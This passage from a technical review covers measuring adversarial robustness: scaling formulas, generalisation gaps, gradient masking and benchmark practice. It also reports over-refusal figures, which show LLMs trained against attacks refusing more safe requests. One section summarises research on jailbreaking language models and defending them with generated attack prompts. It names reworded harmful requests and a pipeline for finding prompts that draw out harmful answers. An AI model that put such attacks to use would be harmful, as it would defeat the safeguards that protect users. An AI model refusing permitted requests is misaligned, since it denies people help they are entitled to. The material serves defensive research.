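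$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and q their FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third remains however large both become. Poorer images raise this floor and also reduce how much the network can gain from having more of them.

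Both terms shrink slowly. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a linear formula that converts the loss into robust accuracy under a 40-step attack. The table applies both formulas to their largest fitted network, trained on 100 million images from their best generator, then removes one limit at a time.

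| Setting | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 316 million weights, 100 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.73 | 71 |
| Unlimited network size | 0.67 | 76 |
| Unlimited images as well | 0.56 | 84 |
| Perfect images as well | 0.48 | 90 |

So the predicted plateau near 90% assumes a perfect generator. With the best one in the study, the formula levels off at about 84%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used the formulas to train better networks. They found that earlier work had used networks too large for the amount of training data. Their network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, beating the 267-million-weight network of Wang and colleagues with the same amount of training compute. Their largest network, with 366 million weights, was trained on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack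 and 93.68% natural accuracy.

Even with unlimited perfect images, getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 700 million times the compute used in Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run. They estimate that 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time would need about 3,000 years to do this.

Such a long extrapolation is uncertain. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87%. The constants also describe one family of networks under one training method, and another architecture could have different ones. The later transformer result is only 1.3 points above the 73.71%, so it neither confirms nor refutes the plateau. The slow progress over the measured range is better established than the exact height of the plateau.

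### When training images never repeat

In the runs used to fit the formulas, the networks saw almost every image only once. Accidental repeats made no noticeable difference. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on 300 million generated images, once each, with no original photographs. It reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% natural accuracy.

When every training image is new to a network, the network cannot have memorised it, so accuracy on the next training batch estimates accuracy on new images from the same generator. The usual adversarial generalisation gap must therefore be small in such a run, apart from any difference between generated images and real photographs. The difference between natural and robust accuracy on the test set was still almost 22 points.

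The early CIFAR-10 model had about 4% adversarial error on its training images and 53% on the test images. The single-pass network had 28% adversarial error on the test images. Bartoldson and colleagues did not publish robust training accuracy for that run, but if its gap was close to zero, its training error was also about 28%. More data almost halved the test error, but by this estimate the training error became about seven times as high.

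If it is right, closing the gap does not solve the problem. The network now fails because it cannot classify all the attacked images correctly even while training on them, not because it memorised its training images. A regulariser that further limits how closely the network fits its training data can therefore help little and may do harm. Larger networks, longer training and better images are more promising. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because people also misclassify some of the attacked images.

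The role of data also changes in single-pass training, where D counts both the distinct images and the amount of training. The data term in the formula therefore includes the benefit of extra weight updates and does not measure a generalisation gap.

### Sampling training prompts for language models

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training usually starts from a fixed set of such prompts. It perturbs the numerical vectors that represent their words to make a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to refuse. A model trained this way may still comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense.

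Hu and colleagues blame the small training set. In their terms, training lowers the adversarial risk on a sample of prompts, but the sample covers too little of the population. They therefore generate new prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Their method, distributional adversarial training, has four steps:

1. Choose a harmful behaviour and the opening of an answer that complies with it.
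2. Hold this answer fixed and have the diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to it.
3. Try the prompts on the target model and keep the 16 that draw out the most harmful answers.
4. Train the target model to refuse these prompts while perturbing their word vectors, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary requests.

They tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours with five kinds of attack, and counted a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeded. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the attacks broke 36% of the behaviours, compared with 77% for the next best method. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 18% and 75%.

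Both the new prompts and the perturbations were necessary. Without the perturbations, attackers broke 88% of behaviours on Llama 3. Increasing the number of distinct prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the strongest attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts mattered as much as their number. At a matched level of helpfulness, the 16 most effective prompts stopped the strongest attack for 78% of behaviours, but the 16 least effective stopped it for only 39%.

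The strongest attack uses the same diffusion technique that produced the training prompts. The results therefore show that robustness carries over to new behaviours, but they are weaker evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. None of the five attacks in the main comparison uses translation or past-tense rewording, although failures on such prompts motivated the work.

The theory behind the method has a similar limit. Hu and colleagues prove that risk on generated prompts is close to risk on real ones if the generator closely matches the real distribution. Their theorem does not cover the error from training on only 1,600 generated prompts or the effect of keeping only the most successful ones.

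Training with the extra prompts also made the models refuse more safe requests, which is the counterpart to the loss of natural accuracy. On a test of whether models answer safe requests that merely sound dangerous, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.46 for Llama 3 and from 0.75 to 0.46 for Qwen. Ordinary adversarial training on a fixed set of prompts lowered Llama 3's score by the same amount, so the extra prompts improved its robustness without further reducing its helpfulness. Ordinary adversarial training lowered Qwen's score only to 0.54, so the greater robustness from the extra prompts came with more refusals of safe requests.

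## How should the gaps be measured and compared?

Two groups each trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD training, as a baseline for their own regularisers. Jin and colleagues report an adversarial generalisation gap of 9.56 points, while Zhang, Gao and colleagues report 42.05. Most of this difference probably comes from when they measured the gap. Jin and colleagues' network had 52.77% robust test accuracy, which is typical of a best checkpoint, while Zhang, Gao and colleagues measured at the end of training. The attack and the choice of training images can also change the reported gap for the same network, and the drop in natural accuracy depends on which normally trained network it is compared with.

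### Attack strength

A weak attack misses some images that a stronger one could make the network misclassify. It therefore understates adversarial error on both training and test images, but not necessarily by the same amount. If it misses a share m of each set, then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + m_{\mathrm{train}} - m_{\mathrm{test}}$$

A weak attack can thus make the gap look either too wide or too narrow.

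*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* reports its gaps under ten-step PGD (PGD-10). The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for wide residual networks. MART gives misclassified images more weight in the loss, and DHAT is an earlier version of the paper's own method, HICAT.

| Training | Robust test accuracy, PGD-10 (%) | Robust test accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | Difference (points) | Adversarial gap, PGD-10 (points) |
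|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 56.25 | 50.67 | 5.58 | 9.52 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 57.80 | 51.90 | 5.90 | 6.90 |
| DHAT | 60.49 | 53.10 | 7.39 | 3.51 |
| HICAT | 61.87 | 54.56 | 7.31 | 2.86 |

HICAT's robust training accuracy under PGD-10 is 64.73%, the sum of its test accuracy (61.87%) and its gap (2.86 points). HICAT classified at least 7.31% of the test images correctly under PGD-10 but not under AutoAttack. If that share were 5% for the training images, the gap under AutoAttack would be 5.17 points, and if it were 10%, the gap would be 0.17 points. The two methods with the narrowest gaps also lost the most test accuracy under the stronger attack, so the ranking by gap may not hold under AutoAttack. HICAT has the highest test accuracy under both attacks, but its lead over MART shrinks from 5.6 points under PGD-10 to 3.9 under AutoAttack.

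Adding more steps to the same attack would not have revealed this. Using 50 PGD steps instead of ten lowered HICAT's accuracy by only 0.76 points, to 61.11%. The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack lowered it to 56.59%. This attack is designed to push the correct class's score below that of the highest-scoring wrong class, whereas ordinary PGD raises the cross-entropy loss. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40-step PGD with the C&W loss for their scaling formulas, and note that accuracies measured this way tend to be only about one point higher than those under AutoAttack.

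### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network resists gradient attacks because its gradients are useless to the attacker, not because its predictions are stable. Suppose a network rounds every pixel value, from 0 to 255, to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels. A tiny change in a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. But the levels are 17 apart, so an attacker who can change each value by 8 can still move 16 of every 17 possible values to a neighbouring level.

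Extreme confidence can have the same effect. If a network's score for the right class is 5 higher than for any other, multiplying all scores by 1,000 raises this lead to 5,000. The predicted classes stay the same, with or without an attack, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the computer rounds the other classes' probabilities to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes and ordinary PGD fails. AutoAttack's second version of PGD avoids this because its loss does not depend on the scale of the scores.

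Masking of this kind could also make the measured generalisation gap too wide. A network is usually more confident about its training images than about new ones, so an attack that fails on confident predictions would tend to fail more often on training images.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, exclude three kinds of model from their leaderboard because standard attacks are unreliable against them:

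- models whose gradient with respect to the image is generally zero
- models that make random choices while classifying an image
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each image they classify.

Such models need an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. The leaderboard also flags results that may be unreliable and lists any lower accuracy obtained with another attack. For the top CIFAR-10 model in the paper, a further attack lowered robust accuracy only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

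AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples, even for a model with a conventional design. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and values of β, and another group's attack found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack for 16 of 20 models. This count doesn't show how large the differences were. Talluri's overview is a secondary source and not always accurate. It states that AutoAttack lowered most of the accuracies it re-tested by more than 10 points, whereas Croce and Hein found this for 13 of 49 models.

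Measuring the gap properly requires running the strong attack on training images too. This takes more compute per image than attacking test images, because AutoAttack runs its four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the previous ones failed, and they fail on more of the training images. A random sample is enough. With 10,000 training and 10,000 test images and accuracies near 50% or 60%, the sampling error of the gap is about 0.7 points. With 1,000 of each, it is about 2.2 points, which is too large to separate many of the methods in the table above.

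### Best or final checkpoint

Results at the final checkpoint show whether a method prevents robust overfitting, and results at the best checkpoint show whether it improves on early stopping alone. In the main CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, adversarial test error differed by 8.2 points between the two checkpoints, which is more than most regularisers gain.

All the figures for a network should come from the same checkpoint. In Yan and colleagues' experiment with stochastic gradient descent, early stopping raised robust accuracy but lowered natural accuracy. Reporting the best robust accuracy (45.81%) with the final natural accuracy (82.37%) would give a combination that neither checkpoint achieved.

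Choosing the checkpoint on the test set makes the result look slightly too good. If ten equally robust checkpoints have measured accuracies with independent sampling errors of half a point, the highest of the ten will be about 0.8 points too high on average. The real bias is usually smaller, because all the checkpoints face the same test images and tend to fail on the same ones. But even the 0.2 points that Rice and colleagues found are comparable to some published improvements. Choosing the checkpoint on a held-out set removes the bias.

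### Which images count as training data

Most training code records accuracy during training, using randomly cropped and flipped images, weights that are still changing during the epoch and, in some networks, dropout. Getting a comparable figure for the finished network requires attacking the plain training images again with the final weights. For example, a hypothetical network might have 84% robust accuracy on plain training images, 78% on cropped and flipped ones, and 50% on test images. Its gap would be 34 points using the plain training images and 28 using the cropped and flipped ones. The difference could be larger with cutout or mixup, which alter the images more. The training figure must also exclude any images held out for early stopping.

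Generated images complicate the choice further. In Bartoldson and colleagues' run with 500 million training images, one image in eight was an original CIFAR-10 photograph. The network therefore saw each photograph about 1,250 times, but each generated image about one and a half times. It had far more opportunity to memorise the photographs, so its gap could be much wider on those than on the generated images.

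A gap between generated training images and real test images may also arise because the network does worse on new images, or because real images are harder for it than generated ones, or both. Testing on held-out generated images separates the two causes. For instance, if robust accuracy is 75% on the generated training images, 74% on new generated images and 71% on real test images, only 1 of the 4 points is a failure to generalise to new images from the same generator.

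### Error or loss

The earlier example of a confident and a less confident network showed that the gap in loss can be narrower for the network that makes more mistakes. The same conflict can affect the choice of checkpoint. Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, and every image is attacked. At an early checkpoint, it gives the right class 70% probability on every training image, 60% on half of the test images and 40% on the other half. At a later checkpoint, it gives the right class 99% on every training image, 95% on six tenths of the test images and 5% on the rest.

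| Checkpoint | Test error (%) | Gap in error (points) | Training loss | Test loss | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 50 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Later | 40 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

The later checkpoint makes fewer mistakes and has a narrower gap in error, but its gap in loss is more than three times as wide as the earlier checkpoint's, because it makes its mistakes with 95% confidence. Early stopping would choose the earlier checkpoint if it were based on loss and the later one if it were based on error.

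"Loss" also refers to different quantities in different papers. For example, the TRADES loss in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formulas is not comparable with the adversarial cross-entropy from PGD training. Robustness usually means getting the right answer, so error should be the main measure, and loss can add information about confidence.

### Why a gap needs test accuracy beside it

A worse model can have a smaller adversarial gap, as an earlier example showed, and the natural-robust difference can mislead in the same way. The three methods in this table are invented. Method A uses a very strong weight penalty, B uses early stopping, and C uses early stopping with a larger network.

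| Method | Natural accuracy, training → test (%) | Robust accuracy, training → test (%) | Adversarial gap (points) | Excess gap (points) | Natural-robust difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 → 63 | 40 → 39 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| B | 89 → 83 | 64 → 51 | 13 | 7 | 32 |
| C | 95 → 87 | 76 → 57 | 19 | 11 | 30 |

Method A has the smallest of all three gaps, but it also has the lowest natural and robust test accuracy. C is the best choice of these networks, even though it has the widest adversarial and excess gaps. Unlike the gaps, the drop in natural accuracy favours C. Compared with a normally trained network that has 95% natural accuracy, the drop is 32 points for A, 12 for B and 8 for C.

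Real networks can also have a smaller gap but lower accuracy. In the HICAT paper's CIFAR-10 tests of adversarial weight perturbation, the gap was 3.47 points for a VGG-16 and 6.90 for a wide residual network. But the VGG-16 had 45.97% AutoAttack accuracy and 67.14% natural accuracy, compared with 51.90% and 82.67% for the wide network.

The difference between natural and adversarial error can also narrow as a network gets worse. Rice and colleagues used TRADES to train a network against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, choosing their own attack settings because the public code had none. Between the best and final checkpoints, adversarial test error rose from 53.6% to 58.2% and natural test error from 15.7% to 33.9%. The difference fell from 37.9 to 24.3 percentage points only because natural error rose more.

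If a paper reports both training and test accuracy, a reader can calculate how much of a narrower gap comes from higher test accuracy and how much from lower training accuracy. Under PGD-10, HICAT's gap was 6.66 points narrower than MART's. Higher test accuracy accounts for 5.62 points of this and lower training accuracy for 1.04, so underfitting explains little of the improvement.

### The reference model for natural accuracy

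*VanillaBench* (July 2026) calculates the drop in natural accuracy for 186 robust models on RobustBench, relative to several references. The "matched" reference is a normally trained network of the same or a similar architecture.

| Dataset and attack | Robust models | Mean cost against the best normal model (points) | Mean cost against the matched reference (points) | Mean cost, exact architecture matches only (points) |
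|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best normal model on CIFAR-10 has 99.5% accuracy, but many of the robust models use architectures that would not reach this even without adversarial training. Comparing normal and robust models with the same architecture removes more than a third of the apparent loss in accuracy on this dataset.

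The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection, a wide residual network, has 93.6% natural and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its natural accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best normal model, but only 2.4 points below the matched references' median of 96.0%.

About half of the matches are approximate, because nobody had published a normal accuracy for the exact architecture. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, 41 of the 96 matched models have an exact match. The approximate matches change the average gap little: it is 7.6 points with them and 7.9 without them.

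On CIFAR-100, the choice of reference model matters a great deal, and at least one reference appears to be wrong. The most robust model has 75.13% natural accuracy, reported as 20.21 points below its approximate match. That puts the match at 95.34%, exactly the figure the paper gives for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. Another wide network in the paper reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the most robust model is 5.6 points below that. The average of 14.0 points from the ten exact matches is more trustworthy than 17.5, although it comes from few models.

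Some figure captions also contradict the results. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% natural accuracy, but the average is 87.49%. Captions give the median of the ten best normal models as 99.44%, while the table gives 99.28%. The tables agree with the text and are the better source.

Even an exact architecture match does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attack used extra training data, which can raise natural accuracy and hide part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The accuracies of the normally trained models also come from different papers with different training procedures. The cleanest comparison is to train one network normally and one adversarially, with the same architecture and the same images. The averages mix models published between 2018 and 2024, so they describe the history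 of the field better than its current state. They do not include the 2025 vision transformer with 95.76% natural accuracy.

### Images that no longer fit their label

Every measurement of adversarial error assumes that the attack has not changed what the image shows. Croce and colleagues rely on radii that researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on CIFAR-10 by asking people to classify attacked images.

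The research team took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network, which had 73.71% robust accuracy. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unaltered versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

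The widely quoted estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from a different calculation, which assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images the network got right. The three people correctly classified about 64% of the other 2,629 images on average, so under this assumption their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, an error of about 9.5%.

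Some of the 9.5-point error is unrelated to the attack, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and people misread some of them anyway. On the same 2,629 images, people were about 25 points less accurate with the attack than without it, which amounts to 6.6% of the full test set. Roughly 3 of the 9.5 points were therefore present before any attack. People saw the attacked images first, which may have helped them with the unaltered versions and made the effect of the attack look larger.

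The study also relied on only three colleagues, too few to represent human vision, and nobody checked whether people could classify the other 7,371 attacked images. The attack targeted a single, unusually robust network. Changes that leave the object clear can fool a weaker network, so images that this attack made invalid may stay valid when the attack targets another model. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. A fair comparison would require testing every model on the same remaining images.

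Invalid images may also widen the adversarial generalisation gap. If an attack makes a training image unrecognisable, a network that has memorised the image can still give the original label, which counts as a success. The network has not memorised new images, so when an attack makes one unrecognisable, it is likely to give a different label, which counts as a failure. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create invalid images, but they did not measure the effect on the gap.

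*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises the radius of 8/255 for another reason, arguing that the test is unrealistically strong because AutoAttack changes images so much at this radius that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. That would matter for a system with a detector, but an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it. Rice and colleagues list detection among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated. The objection is a good reason to test at smaller radii as well, but it doesn't make the results at 8/255 wrong.

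### What to report

A comparison of methods should include:

- natural and robust accuracy on both training and test images, all from the same checkpoint, so that readers can calculate every gap themselves
- the allowed set, the radius and the attack, with AutoAttack on both training and test images, and an adaptive attack if the method may mask gradients
- results at a checkpoint chosen on held-out images and at the end of training
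- whether the training figures come from plain, augmented or generated images
- an early-stopped PGD baseline with the same architecture and data
- a normally trained network with the same architecture and data, if the comparison includes the natural accuracy cost
- the number of training runs and the variation between them.
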